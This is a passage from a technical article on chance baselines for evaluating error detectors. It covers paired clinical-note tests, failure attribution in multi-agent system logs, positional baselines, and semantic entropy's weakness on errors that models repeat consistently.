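The opposite habit, flagging too much, is more common in the clinical study by Zhang and Beheshti. They tested 15 open models that a hospital could run on its own computers, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Five had extra medical training. The models checked 1,300 notes from four test sets: part of MEDEC, an English and a Chinese set from the MedErrBench collection, and a Japanese set called MedRECT.

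All four sets contain planted errors, so most erroneous notes have a correct counterpart that describes the same patient. In one pair, the cause of an infection is *Streptococcus pneumoniae* in the faulty note and *Haemophilus influenzae* in the correct one. The models checked each note separately, and Zhang and Beheshti matched the results afterwards, with four possible outcomes for each pair.

| | Correct note passed | Correct note flagged |
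|---|---|---|
| **Erroneous note flagged** | both correct | both flagged |
| **Erroneous note passed** | both passed | both wrong |

The both-correct rate is the share of pairs in the upper left cell. It cannot exceed either recall or specificity (one minus the false-positive rate), since the model must both flag the erroneous note and pass the correct one. A detector that flags every note therefore has a both-correct rate of zero, despite its high F1.

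A guesser that flags each note with probability q gets both notes in a pair right with probability q(1 − q). For a fair coin this is 25%, the reference line that Zhang and Beheshti draw. No such guesser can expect to do better, because q(1 − q) is largest when q is one half. A guesser that flags 90% of notes would get both right in only 9% of pairs. On the Japanese set, where 190 of the 295 notes contain errors, a guesser that flags notes at that same rate would reach 22.9%. A guesser that knew which notes were paired could flag exactly one in each pair and get both right half the time, but the models were not given the pairings.

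Each model ran on every test set four times, with two prompts and two ways of generating text. Of the 15 models, 13 had an average both-correct rate below 25%. The exceptions were Qwen 3-32B, a general model from Alibaba, with 28.0%, and UltraMedical 70B, a medical version of Meta's Llama 3, with 25.7%. Google's Gemma 3-4B had the lowest rate, at 4.6%.

### How the both-correct rate relates to J

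A both-correct rate below 25% is compatible with a positive J. Suppose that every note belongs to exactly one pair. The detector flags the erroneous note in the pairs where both verdicts are correct and in those where it flags both notes, so

recall = both correct + both flagged.

It flags the correct note in the pairs where it flags both and in those where both verdicts are wrong:

false-positive rate = both flagged + both wrong.

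Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the pairs in which it flags both notes:

J = both correct − both wrong.

J is positive when the detector gets more pairs entirely right than entirely wrong, and negative when it gets more entirely wrong. Pairs in which it gives both notes the same verdict do not affect the sign. A detector that guesses at random is equally likely to get a pair entirely right or entirely wrong, whatever its flag rate.

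Zhang and Beheshti publish each model's average recall and specificity, which are enough to calculate J. The last column below is the both-correct rate minus J. It is approximate because 25 MEDEC error notes had no partner and many Japanese error notes share a correct note.

| Detector | Both correct | Recall | False-positive rate | J | Both wrong (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
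| Fair coin | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Of the 13 models below the 25% line, 12 have a positive J. The exception is Mistral 7B, at −0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. Several of the positive values are only 0.01 to 0.03 and may also be noise. But when MedGemma 27B, Google's medical version of Gemma, gave the two notes of a pair different verdicts, it flagged the faulty one about four times out of five, compared with half the time expected by chance.

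The coin gets more pairs right than MedGemma because it more often gives the two items in a pair different verdicts, in half of all pairs against fewer than a third. It also gets a quarter of the pairs entirely wrong, as many as it gets entirely right by luck, but the both-correct rate counts only the pairs it gets right.

### Why most models fall below the coin

One reason these detectors score below random is how often they flag notes. Gemma 3-4B flagged 93% of the correct notes, so its both-correct rate could not exceed about 7%, however well it did on the erroneous ones.

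The other reason is that a model's verdicts on two nearly identical notes tend to agree. Zhang and Beheshti measure this with what they call the independence ratio, which is the actual both-correct rate divided by the product of recall and specificity. The ratio would be 1 if the verdicts on the two notes in a pair were independent. It averaged 0.73 and was below 1 for every model on every test set.

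Roughly two thirds of the average shortfall from the 25% line came from the agreement between paired verdicts. The product of recall and specificity averaged 21.9%, about three points below the line, while the actual both-correct rate averaged 15.4%, another six and a half points lower.

This kind of agreement is to be expected, because the two notes differ in only one sentence. If a case looks suspicious for reasons unrelated to the planted error, a model will tend to flag both versions. For example, a detector could give both notes the same verdict in 85% of pairs and flag only the faulty note in the other 15%. Its J would be 0.15, but its both-correct rate would be 15%, ten points below the 25% expected from a coin flip, which has no ability to detect errors.

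A detector can therefore have a lower both-correct rate than a guesser with the same flag rate just by being consistent about the shared text, so even that guesser is not a safe comparison on this measure. On F1, comparing the detector with such a guesser does show whether J is positive or negative.

Zhang and Beheshti still have good reasons to want a paired test. Users need a detector to flag faulty notes and leave sound ones alone, but F1 can be high even when the detector fails to leave sound notes alone. A model that always gives the same verdict scores poorly on the paired measure. Zhang and Beheshti propose the measure as a check before a hospital adopts a model, and a hospital would be right to hesitate over a model that gets both notes right in a tenth of pairs. They also say that the 25% figure applies only to balanced sets and that the independence ratio is the more general reference.

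It is harder to accept the paper's conclusion that most of the models cannot tell a faulty note from its clean counterpart at all. This fits Mistral 7B and perhaps Gemma 3-4B, but MedGemma 27B and Llama 3.1-70B discriminate weakly in the right direction. A both-correct rate below 25% shows that a model seldom gets both notes right. Whether the model discriminates also depends on how often it gets both wrong, which that rate does not measure.

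### High F1 scores from frequent flags

Capable models scored below the random row on ReaLMistake because they rarely flagged errors, while weak clinical models scored above it because they flagged errors often. Across the 60 combinations of model and test set, Zhang and Beheshti found that flag rate had a correlation of 0.85 with F1 and −0.49 with the both-correct rate.

F1 and the both-correct rate were almost uncorrelated on average (−0.06), but the correlation varied widely between sets. It was −0.66 on the MEDEC notes and 0.31 on the English MedErrBench notes. On three of the four sets, none of the three models with the highest F1 was among the three with the highest both-correct rate. In 32 of the 60 cases, a model had an F1 of at least 0.6 but a both-correct rate below 25%.

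The MEDEC notes are the clearest example. The three models with the highest F1 were Gemma 3-4B, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B, all small models that flagged 94 to 95% of the notes. They also had the three lowest both-correct rates, between 4.5 and 5.9%. Gemma's average F1 was 0.68. Flagging every note would have scored 0.685, because 52% of the notes contain an error.

Zhang and Beheshti also ran a proprietary model, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, on the same notes. Its F1 was 0.66, slightly lower than Gemma 3-4B's, so someone choosing by F1 would have preferred Gemma. But GPT-5 mini got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs, compared with 5.5% for Gemma, and its balanced accuracy was 0.69, which gives a J of about 0.38.

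GPT-5 mini's independence ratio was 0.90, since its recall and specificity would have given 47.1% if the paired verdicts had been independent. The result comes from two runs on one test set, and Zhang and Beheshti point out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model was trained on these notes. Still, it shows that the notes themselves allow higher rates than the open models reached.

Size and medical training both helped on average, but not reliably. MedGemma 27B got both notes right more than twice as often as the general Gemma 3-27B. Part of this gain came from flagging less often, which brought its flag rate closer to one half, but its J was also higher, at 0.17 against 0.06. Among the Qwen models, the 32-billion-parameter version did best, and the 8-billion version did worse than the 4-billion version.

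### Quoting the right sentence and giving the wrong verdict

The models had to quote the passage they based each verdict on. Zhang and Beheshti used these quotations to find out why models so often flagged both notes. They counted a quotation as a hit if it contained the altered sentence, fell within it, or covered at least 60% of its words.

On the MEDEC notes, the model quoted the altered sentence from the faulty note in 69% of these failed pairs, on average, compared with 12.6% expected from picking a sentence at random. The figure was 87% on the English MedErrBench notes and 42% on the Japanese ones, where a random pick would succeed about one time in ten. In 38% of the failed MEDEC pairs, the model flagged both notes, quoting the altered sentence from the faulty note and the corresponding sentence from the correct one.

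Zhang and Beheshti take this to mean that the models can locate the right passage but fail to judge whether it is wrong. To check that the result did not depend on counting shared words, they repeated the analysis with two programs that compare sentences by meaning. The altered sentence was the closest match to the quotation in 65% and 67% of cases.

A less flattering explanation, which the paper partly concedes, is that the model tends to quote the sentence that names the diagnosis, whether or not it is wrong. The planted errors concern diagnoses, treatments and the organisms that cause infections, so a model that always quoted that sentence would appear to locate many errors. It would also produce hits on both notes in a pair, as happened in 38% of pairs. Comparing quotations by meaning does not rule this out, because it tests how the overlap is measured, not why the model chose the sentence.

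Either explanation fits a J near zero. A model that flags the diagnosis sentence in both versions has identified where errors tend to occur but has not detected this error.

### Prompts that change the flag rate

How often a language model flags errors depends partly on how the prompt is worded. Two of the four ReaLMistake prompts asked the model to detect errors in an answer, and the other two used the same definition of an error but asked it to evaluate whether the answer was valid. Kamoi and colleagues found that asking for errors raised recall by 17 percentage points on average.

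They also swapped the order of the two possible verdicts at the end of the prompt within each wording. This changed recall by an average of 16 points for the first wording and 27 for the second. The main text and an appendix caption contradict each other on which order produced higher recall, so only the size of the effect is certain. The effects varied greatly between models and tasks, with standard deviations of 20 to 24 points, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 were less sensitive than the other models. Precision showed no consistent trend. Changes like these can move a detector's score from one side of the random baseline to the other without making its flags any more reliable.

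Longer instructions can have even larger effects. Kamoi and colleagues added four steps to one prompt: read the task carefully, read the answer carefully, check every requirement, and then choose a verdict. Qwen 1.5 14B's recall on Llama 2's fact-verification answers fell by 70.5 points, its F1 by 53.9, and its precision by 13.2. Combining verdicts did not help either. When they took the majority of 12 verdicts from three open models on Llama 2's answerability questions, recall was 0.8%, lower than for any of the three models alone. A majority vote flags an answer only if most of the verdicts do, so it cannot make up for models that seldom flag.

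Zhang and Beheshti deliberately changed the flag rate by using two prompts. The neutral prompt described a skilled doctor reviewing a note. In the conservative prompt, they told the model to flag an error only if the text clearly supported it, and to prefer "no error" if the note was ambiguous. These are the results for MedGemma 27B on the MEDEC notes, where the two runs differed only in the prompt.

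| | Neutral prompt | Conservative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Recall | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| False-positive rate | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| J | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| F1 of a prevalence-rate guesser | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| F1 of a same-rate guesser | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The model's F1 is well above the random row with one prompt and well below it with the other. In both runs, the model beats a random guesser that flags equally often. Its precision is higher in the run with the lower F1, at 72% compared with 58.5%.

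On at least one test set, seven of the 15 models flagged at least 60% of notes under the neutral prompt but less than 40% under the conservative one. Flagging rates also varied with the language of the notes. Averaged over all four runs, Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. Error rates differ between those two sets, but a single note doesn't reveal its set's error rate. Under each prompt, at least 13 of the 15 models stayed below a both-correct rate of 25%, so neither prompt solved the problem that Zhang and Beheshti were investigating.

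J also changed, from 0.19 to 0.11 for MedGemma and sometimes by much more. On the English MedErrBench notes, Llama 3.1-70B had a J of 0.09 with the neutral prompt and 0.38 with the conservative one. Much of that difference comes from the flag rate rather than from a gain in ability. A guesser's expected J is zero at every flag rate, but the highest J a detector can reach depends on the flag rate. If it flags fewer items than there are errors, J cannot exceed q/p, which it reaches when every flag is right. If it flags more, the limit is (1 − q)/(1 − p), which it reaches when it misses no errors.

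Half of the notes were wrong, and Llama 3.1-70B flagged 96% of all the notes with the neutral prompt. The highest J possible at that rate was about 0.09, and Llama reached it because every note it passed was correct. GPT-4's J of 0.07 on its own fact-verification answers was also the maximum for a detector that flags 4.3% of them. A small positive J at an extreme flag rate is therefore weak evidence of poor discrimination, because the detector may have been right about all of the few items it flagged or the few it passed.

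## Baselines for finding where the error is

Guessing succeeds less often when a detector has to name the faulty sentence or step than when it answers yes or no, because there are many more wrong answers. The chance of guessing correctly depends on the number of sentences or steps and on whether errors tend to fall in the same place.

### Chance levels for naming a place

Suppose a text has n sentences and exactly one contains an error. A guesser that picks a sentence at random is right with probability 1/n. If it picks k different sentences and succeeds when the faulty one is among them, the probability is k/n.

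Texts in a test usually differ in length, so the chance level is the mean of 1/n over the texts, where n is the number of sentences in each text. This is higher than one divided by the mean length. For example, a guesser has a 1/2 chance on a text of 2 sentences and a 1/18 chance on a text of 18, an average of 28%. Using the mean length of 10 sentences would give a chance level of only 10%, and a detector that scored 20% would seem twice as good as guessing when it was worse.

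If the test includes correct texts, a guesser can also answer "no error" every time. On MEDEC, that answer would be right for about half the notes.

Some researchers also accept near misses. With a tolerance of ±w, a guess counts as correct if it is within w steps of the error. Up to 2w + 1 answers are then acceptable, or w + 1 if the error is at the very start or end of a long text. On a ten-step text with a tolerance of ±5, a detector that always names the fifth step is scored as correct wherever the error is.

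### The Who&When test

In a multi-agent system, several language-model agents take turns working on a task, each with its own role and tools, such as a web browser. When the task fails, developers want to know which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could identify both.

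Zhang and colleagues' test set, Who&When, contains logs of 184 failed tasks. Of these, 126 come from systems assembled by an algorithm and have 5 to 10 steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and have 5 to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the agent and step responsible for each failure. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a step whose correction would have made the task succeed, and use the earliest if there are several.

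They tried three ways of prompting GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. They ran each method with and without giving the model the correct answer to the original task. The table shows the percentage of logs each method got right.

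| Method | Agent, generated systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, generated systems | Step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once, with answer | 54.3 | 55.2 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| All-at-once, without | 51.1 | 53.4 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Step-by-step, with answer | 35.2 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| Step-by-step, without | 26.0 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Binary search, with answer | 44.1 | 51.7 | 24.0 | 6.9 |
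| Binary search, without | 30.1 | 36.2 | 16.6 | 6.9 |
| Random row | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |

All-at-once was the best method for finding the agent at fault, averaging 53.5% against 20.6% for the random baseline. For finding the step, it averaged 8.7%, below the random baseline's 11.6%. Zhang and colleagues write that every method beat the random baseline on agents, but the step-by-step method without the answer did not on the generated systems.

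Allowing a tolerance changed how the methods ranked. On the hand-built system's logs, all-at-once rose from 4.4% for the exact step to 43.1% with a tolerance of ±5 steps, ahead of binary search (36.2%) and step-by-step (33.6%). But the tolerance also helps random guessing. All but the shortest logs have between 6 and 11 acceptable answers, so a random pick would succeed between 25% and 46% of the time, and the 43.1% may be no better than chance.

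Accuracy also fell as logs grew longer, and all three methods came close to zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps. A random pick would be right about 1% of the time on those logs, so part of the decline comes from having more steps to choose from.

### Right agent, wrong step

An agent usually acts many times in one log. If the web-browsing agent takes 12 turns and one of them ruined the task, a method that blames this agent and picks one of its turns at random has a 1 in 12 chance of naming the right step. All-at-once did little better than this on the hand-built system. When it named the right agent, it also named the right step in at most 7 to 10% of logs.

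Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the model reads. Judging an agent requires an overview of the conversation, while finding one step requires picking out a detail, which language models often fail to do in long texts. They also combined two methods, using all-at-once to choose the agent and then step-by-step to check only that agent's turns. This raised step accuracy on the hand-built system to 12.3%, but used almost nine times as many tokens as all-at-once.

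Miscounting could make a method score worse than guessing, while difficulty with details could, by itself, only reduce it to guessing. The example log in the all-at-once prompt has no step numbers, so the model has to count the turns itself, starting from zero. In the other two methods, a program does the counting. If a model always picked the right turn but counted from one, it would name the correct agent every time and still get every step number wrong.

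Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, showed GPT-4o runs whose steps were numbered. The model named the right step in 30.2% of the generated systems' logs and 17.2% of the hand-built system's, far more than with the all-at-once prompt. The numbering probably explains the improvement, but their prompt may have differed in other ways. Off-by-one errors can't fully explain the all-at-once prompt's low accuracy, because counting answers within one step of the right one as correct raised it to only 12.1% on the hand-built system.

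### Checking the random row

The claim that all-at-once does worse than random also depends on the random row, which seems to be wrong in two places. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that picking a step uniformly at random would find the error in 4.2% of the hand-built system's logs, which matches the table, but in 12.0% of the generated systems' logs, where the table has 19.1%. Their 12.0% is more plausible, because logs of 5 to 10 steps must have a chance level between 10% and 20%, and it would be 19.1% only if nearly all of them had about five steps.

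With the lower figure, the random row averages 8.1% for steps, so all-at-once, at 8.7%, is no longer below it. On the hand-built system, the two all-at-once scores correspond to about three correct logs and two, and guessing would get 2.4 on average. The all-at-once prompt therefore identified steps about as well as guessing would. Without the answer, the other two methods scored below the printed random row on the generated systems, but they were above the recalculated level.

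The other doubtful figure is the 12.0% for agents on the hand-built system. No log involves more than five agents, so a random pick among those present would be right at least 20% of the time. Every method scored well above that.

*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) repeats the row and presents FAMAS, which runs the failed task another 20 times and looks for actions that occur more often in failed runs than in successful ones. Before this comparison, a language model converts each log into a list of agents, actions and resulting states, and groups those that mean the same thing. FAMAS identified the right agent in 57.6% of the logs and the right action in 29.3%, and took an average of 105 minutes per failure.

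Ge and colleagues report a random baseline with the same four values as the one in Who&When. Their totals, 23.71% for agents and 14.36% for actions, are averages of those values weighted by the number of logs. They therefore seem to have copied the row from Who&When, so the match does not confirm the Who&When values.

The copied random baseline may not suit FAMAS, which groups equivalent actions and so has fewer candidates to choose from than there are steps. Ge and colleagues also give the longest hand-built log as 65 steps, half the length reported in Who&When. If all the logs were half as long by their count, random picks would be right about 8% of the time instead of 4.2%. FAMAS scored 41.4% on these logs, which would still be far above chance.

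One variant of FAMAS scored below random, with no correct answers on the 126 generated systems. It used Tarantula, an older formula for finding faults in software, which gives the maximum score to every action that never occurs in a successful run. Several actions can then tie for first place, and Ge and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the faulty action ranks first alone. Breaking ties at random would have given the variant some correct answers.

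### Positional baselines

A positional baseline uses only information about where errors usually occur, which a uniform guess ignores. It always names the first step, the last, or the position where errors were most common in other data. Its accuracy is the share of texts with an error at that position, so it beats a uniform guess when this share is higher than the mean of 1/n.

If all texts have the same length, always guessing the most common error position is at least as accurate as guessing uniformly at random. The shares of errors at the n positions add up to 1, so the largest share is at least 1/n, and it equals 1/n only when errors are spread evenly.

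The position that a baseline guesses should be chosen on held-out data, because in a small test some position will be the most common by luck. Naagarajan and Streif compare the rules of always guessing the first, middle or last step on a random half of the runs, score the best rule on the other half, and average over many splits. They report a method's lift, which is its accuracy minus that of the best positional rule.

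On the hand-built system in Who&When, always naming the last step is right 12.1% of the time, nearly three times as often as a uniform guess. With GPT-4o, the best of Zhang and colleagues' three basic methods scored 8.8% on that system, which is better than the random baseline but worse than always naming the last step. Their combined method scored 12.3%, about the same as the last-step rule. Naagarajan and Streif compared ten published results on Who&When with the best positional rule, and six beat it by more than sampling noise. The highest score was 51.6% on the generated systems, where always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time.

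*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested positional rules on newer benchmarks, including Who&When Pro, which succeeds Who&When and contains planted errors, and AFTraj, which contains both planted and natural ones. The table combines results from both audits.

| Test | Positional rule | Rule's accuracy | Detector | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop | last step | 96% | internal activations | 12% |
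| τ-bench, airline | last step | 88% | internal activations | 53% |
| Who&When Pro, video | last step | 63.3% | GPT-4.1 | 59.8% |
| AFTraj | fourth turn | 25.8% | GPT-4.1 | 50.3% |

In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The detector in the first two rows names the step at which the agent's internal activations differ most from those in successful runs. Always naming the last step does so well because of how Naagarajan and Streif label the failures. They replay runs to find the first action that made the goal unreachable. If there is none because the agent gave up, they label the point where it gave up, which is usually at the end. In a larger set of 596 failures, replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66. When they scored only failures with a confirmed step, the best positional rule fell to near chance.

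A detector can therefore score below the rule because it uses a different definition of the error. Mistral-Small-24B, an open model, named the labelled step in 41% of the airline failures. When Naagarajan and Streif told the model that the decisive step in these failures is the point where the agent gives up, its score rose to 85%, still slightly below the rule's 88%. In a second set of airline failures, from a larger agent, the same instruction raised the model's score from 5% to 31%, while the rule scored 67%.

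A detector can also find errors that the rule of always naming the last step would miss, and still score lower overall. On 168 runs of one video system, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 located 27 of the 45 errors that were not at the last step, while the rule would have found none of them. But GPT-4.1 missed 39 errors that were at the last step, so it scored 7 points lower than the rule.

Planted errors can leave traces that have nothing to do with position. In the part of Who&When Pro that uses an agent for text games, the agent's written reasoning stops after the planted error. A rule that names the last step with any reasoning finds 310 of the 311 errors (99.7%), while GPT-4.1 finds 58.8%. Rules that name the final or penultimate step find only two. Xu and Gao trained two small models on these labels, and both models found nearly every error. The models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points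 when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. So even where positional baselines score poorly, a detector may be able to find the error without understanding it.

### Ten guesses per paper

Some tests let a detector name several places. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) contains 713 pairs, each made up of a peer-reviewed paper and an error that a language model inserted to invalidate one of the paper's key claims. The detector lists the passages it rates most likely to contain the error, and an automated measure checks whether the inserted error is among them. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors when it could list ten passages.

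The chance level for this score is 10/n if exactly one of n passages counts as correct. For a paper of 300 sentences with the error in one of them, that is 3.3%. It is higher if the error affects several sentences and naming any of them is enough. With m acceptable sentences, the probability that at least one of k random picks is right is

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sentences from n. Three acceptable sentences out of 300 raise the chance level to 9.7%. Guessing would reach 39.1% only if a paper had about 26 passages to choose from, so GPT-5 was probably well above a uniform guess, provided that the matching rule does not accept very large regions of text.

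A baseline that picks passages by position or a similar rule would be a harder test than a uniform guess. The errors invalidate key claims, so they may cluster in the passages that state or support those claims. A program that always listed such passages could beat a uniform guess without detecting anything. A similar tendency may explain why clinical models so often quoted the altered sentence in a faulty note.

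A score that allows ten guesses also leaves out the work of checking them. If each successful list contains one match, an average list has 0.39 matches, so about 96% of the passages GPT-5 listed were not the planted error. Some of them may have contained natural errors, which don't count toward the score.

### When a failure has several causes

These baselines assume that each failure has one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often untrue. If a system writes code before searching the web, one analyst may consider writing the code first the decisive mistake, while another accepts the plan and blames a later step. A detector that agrees with the second analyst would be marked wrong on a test labelled by the first.

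The instructions for Who&When support this objection. The formal definition selects the earliest decisive error, but under the guidelines, annotators choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, which may come later. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81% of the logs in TRAIL, another collection of agent logs, contain more than one marked error.

Accepting several answers also makes guessing easier. If three steps in an eight-step log are acceptable, a random pick succeeds 37.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% if only one is. A detector's score can therefore rise when researchers accept more answers, even if the detector is no better relative to chance.

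MP-Bench, built by In and colleagues, allows for a failure to have several causes. Three experts independently marked every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 logs, and 56% of the marked steps were marked by only one expert. The test ranks the marked steps by how many experts chose them. Each language model analyses a log three times, and the steps it names most often go to the top of its own ranking.

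The score, nDCG, compares the two rankings. Each step gets credit according to how many experts marked it, and less credit the lower the model ranks it. Dividing the total by the ideal ranking's total gives a score from 0 to 1. The main version counts only the top five steps and gives extra weight to those with more votes. Its results for random rankings and two of the models were as follows.

| Ranking | Hand-built system | Generated systems |
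|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Random rankings score much higher on the generated systems, where logs average 8 steps, than on the hand-built system, where they average 33. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scores higher on the generated systems, but it does better relative to chance on the hand-built system, where it gets 3.4 times the random score, compared with 2.5 times on the generated systems.

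When credit rises in equal increments with the number of votes, o3-mini scores 0.409 on the generated systems, slightly below the random ranking's 0.415, although In and colleagues state that all six models they tested are well above random. One possible reason is that o3-mini named too few steps, since this version of the score gives more credit for including steps that only one expert marked.

The MP-Bench paper concludes that the near-random results on Who&When came from assuming a single cause, not from the models' lack of ability. The experiment doesn't isolate that assumption, because MP-Bench also uses a different measure, combines several answers from each model, and tests newer models than GPT-4o. A more direct test would score the same answers against labels that assume a single cause and labels that don't. MP-Bench also has no positional baseline, such as always naming the last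 step. It draws on the same two kinds of system as Who&When, where that baseline was nearly three times as accurate as a uniform guess on the hand-built system.

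## Error types that detectors rate as safer than correct answers

Few of the detectors described so far clearly rate correct work as more suspect than faulty work across a whole test. GPT-3.5's verdicts on fact verification at first looked reversed, but its J was slightly above zero. Such reversals are easier to find within a single type of error. A detector can catch most mistakes and still rate one type as safer than correct answers.

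### Chance recall for one type of error

Suppose a detector flags 20% of correct answers, 60% of answers with an arithmetic error, and 12% of answers that omit a required step. Random guessing would flag every kind of answer at the same rate, so its recall on any error type would equal its false-positive rate. The chance level for this detector's recall on each error type is therefore its own false-positive rate, 20%. Its recall is 40 percentage points above chance on arithmetic errors and 8 points below chance on omissions.

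Prevalence is the wrong baseline for recall on a single error type because correct answers have no error type. If 70% of the answers in the test contain some error, a guesser that flags answers at random at that rate flags 70% of each type. The detector then appears to do worse than chance even on arithmetic errors, which it flags three times as often as correct answers. If 5% of the answers are omissions, using that figure as the baseline instead makes a recall of 12% on omissions look better than chance.

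The overall flag rate is also a misleading baseline because it includes flags on other types of error. In a test with 100 correct answers, 50 arithmetic errors and 50 omissions, the detector would flag 20 correct answers, 30 arithmetic errors and 6 omissions, or 28% of all answers. If it flagged 24% of omissions instead of 12%, its overall flag rate would be 31%. Its recall on omissions would then be below the overall flag rate but above chance, which is the 20% rate at which it flags correct answers.

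Results for a single error type rest on fewer items, so luck affects them more. Here the detector flags six of the 50 omissions. A guesser that flags 20% of items at random would flag ten on average, and six or fewer about one time in ten. With 500 omissions and the same percentages, luck would be very unlikely to explain the gap.

For a detector that gives scores, the AUROC for one error type compares errors of that type with all correct items. Fox and colleagues made the yes/no version of this comparison for omissions in clinical notes and found a result close to chance, but not below it.

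### Errors that a model repeats every time

Some detectors look for errors in a language model's answers by asking the same question several times. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the answer can change, and it tends to change more when the model has no firm answer. Semantic entropy measures this variation. A program groups the sampled answers by meaning and, in the simplest version, calculates −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of samples in group i. The entropy is 0.61 if seven of ten samples give one answer and three give another, and zero if all ten agree. The detector treats higher entropy as a sign of error.

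*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) describes several detectors that do not resample. Some use the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. A method called p(True) prompts the model to judge whether its answer is correct and uses the probability the model assigns to "true". A probe is a small classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal activations.

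In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors, in which a model keeps giving the same wrong answer when sampled repeatedly. They call other errors inconsistent. All four types of detector they tested struggled to detect the self-consistent errors.

### Why semantic entropy can fall below one half

Semantic entropy cannot do better than chance at detecting errors that a model repeats every time, and it can do much worse. These errors have an entropy of zero, which is the lowest possible error score.

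Suppose that all self-consistent errors have zero entropy, and that a share f of correct answers does too. A self-consistent error ties with each of those correct answers, which counts as half a point. The remaining correct answers show some variation, so they get higher error scores than the error does, and the detector earns nothing on those pairs. Therefore

AUROC = f × ½ + (1 − f) × 0 = f/2.

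An entropy-based detector's AUROC can't exceed 0.5 on errors that the model repeats in every sample, because those errors have zero entropy. It reaches 0.5 only if every correct answer also has zero entropy. If 72% of correct answers had zero entropy, for example, AUROC would be 0.36.

Measured values can depart from this formula. If researchers identify self-consistent errors with one set of samples and calculate entropy from another, an error can meet the definition in the first set even though the model's answers vary in the second. For example, a model that gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time has a 46% chance of repeating it in all of 15 samples, and a 60% chance of repeating it in all of ten further samples. The program that groups answers by meaning can also make mistakes, such as putting two phrasings of one answer in different groups.

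A small number of such cases can raise AUROC considerably. Let e be the share of self-consistent errors with zero entropy, and let a be the probability that an error with some entropy scores higher than a correct answer with some entropy. Then

AUROC = e × f/2 + (1 − e) × (f + (1 − f) × a).

With f = 0.72 and a = 0.5, AUROC is 0.36 when all the errors have zero entropy, 0.41 when 90% do, and 0.51 when 70% do.

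The definition selects exactly the errors that resampling cannot reveal, so a poor result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from it. But all four types of detector struggled, including those that don't rely on resampling, for which the definition doesn't guarantee a poor result. Models may repeat some errors so reliably because the false claims are common in the training text, but this is a conjecture.

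### How an average hides the failure

A detector's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs on the different types of error, weighted by each type's share of all errors. This is because every pair contains one error, and the same correct answers serve as the comparison for every type. If 20% of errors are self-consistent, with an AUROC of 0.36, and the rest have an AUROC of 0.90, the overall figure is

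0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.79.

Most readers would call that a good detector. With these values, the overall AUROC would fall below 0.5 only if self-consistent errors made up more than 74% of all errors.

Overall figures in other studies could also hide errors that a detector rates as safer than correct answers. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) reports AUROCs for semantic entropy of 0.69 on answers from Llama 3.2-3B and 0.89 on answers from Qwen 2.5-3B, two small models that answered trivia questions from memory. An AUROC of 0.69 could come from moderate performance on every error, or from 0.36 on 40% of the errors and 0.91 on the rest. The reported AUROCs are also imprecise because the models answered only 12 and 5 of 200 questions correctly, respectively.

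The weights also change from one model to the next. Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors become much less frequent as models grow larger, while self-consistent errors stay as frequent or become more so. Suppose a small model makes 100 errors and a larger one makes 40, and 10 of each model's errors are self-consistent. With the AUROCs used above, the overall AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.77, although the detector is no worse on either type.

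J behaves the same way. The detector that flags 60% of arithmetic errors and 12% of omissions has an overall recall of 36% when the two error types are equally common, so its overall J is 0.16.

### Using a second model

Tan and colleagues observed that self-consistent errors often differ between language models, so a second model may help detect an error that the first one always makes. Their "cross-model probe" therefore combines evidence from the internal activations of both the model that produced the answer and a second model that serves as a verifier.

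The cross-model probe detected self-consistent errors significantly better in all three model families tested. It requires access to the verifier's activations, which companies do not usually provide for their commercial models. It also helps little when both models make the same mistake.

### Detectors that share the writer's mistake

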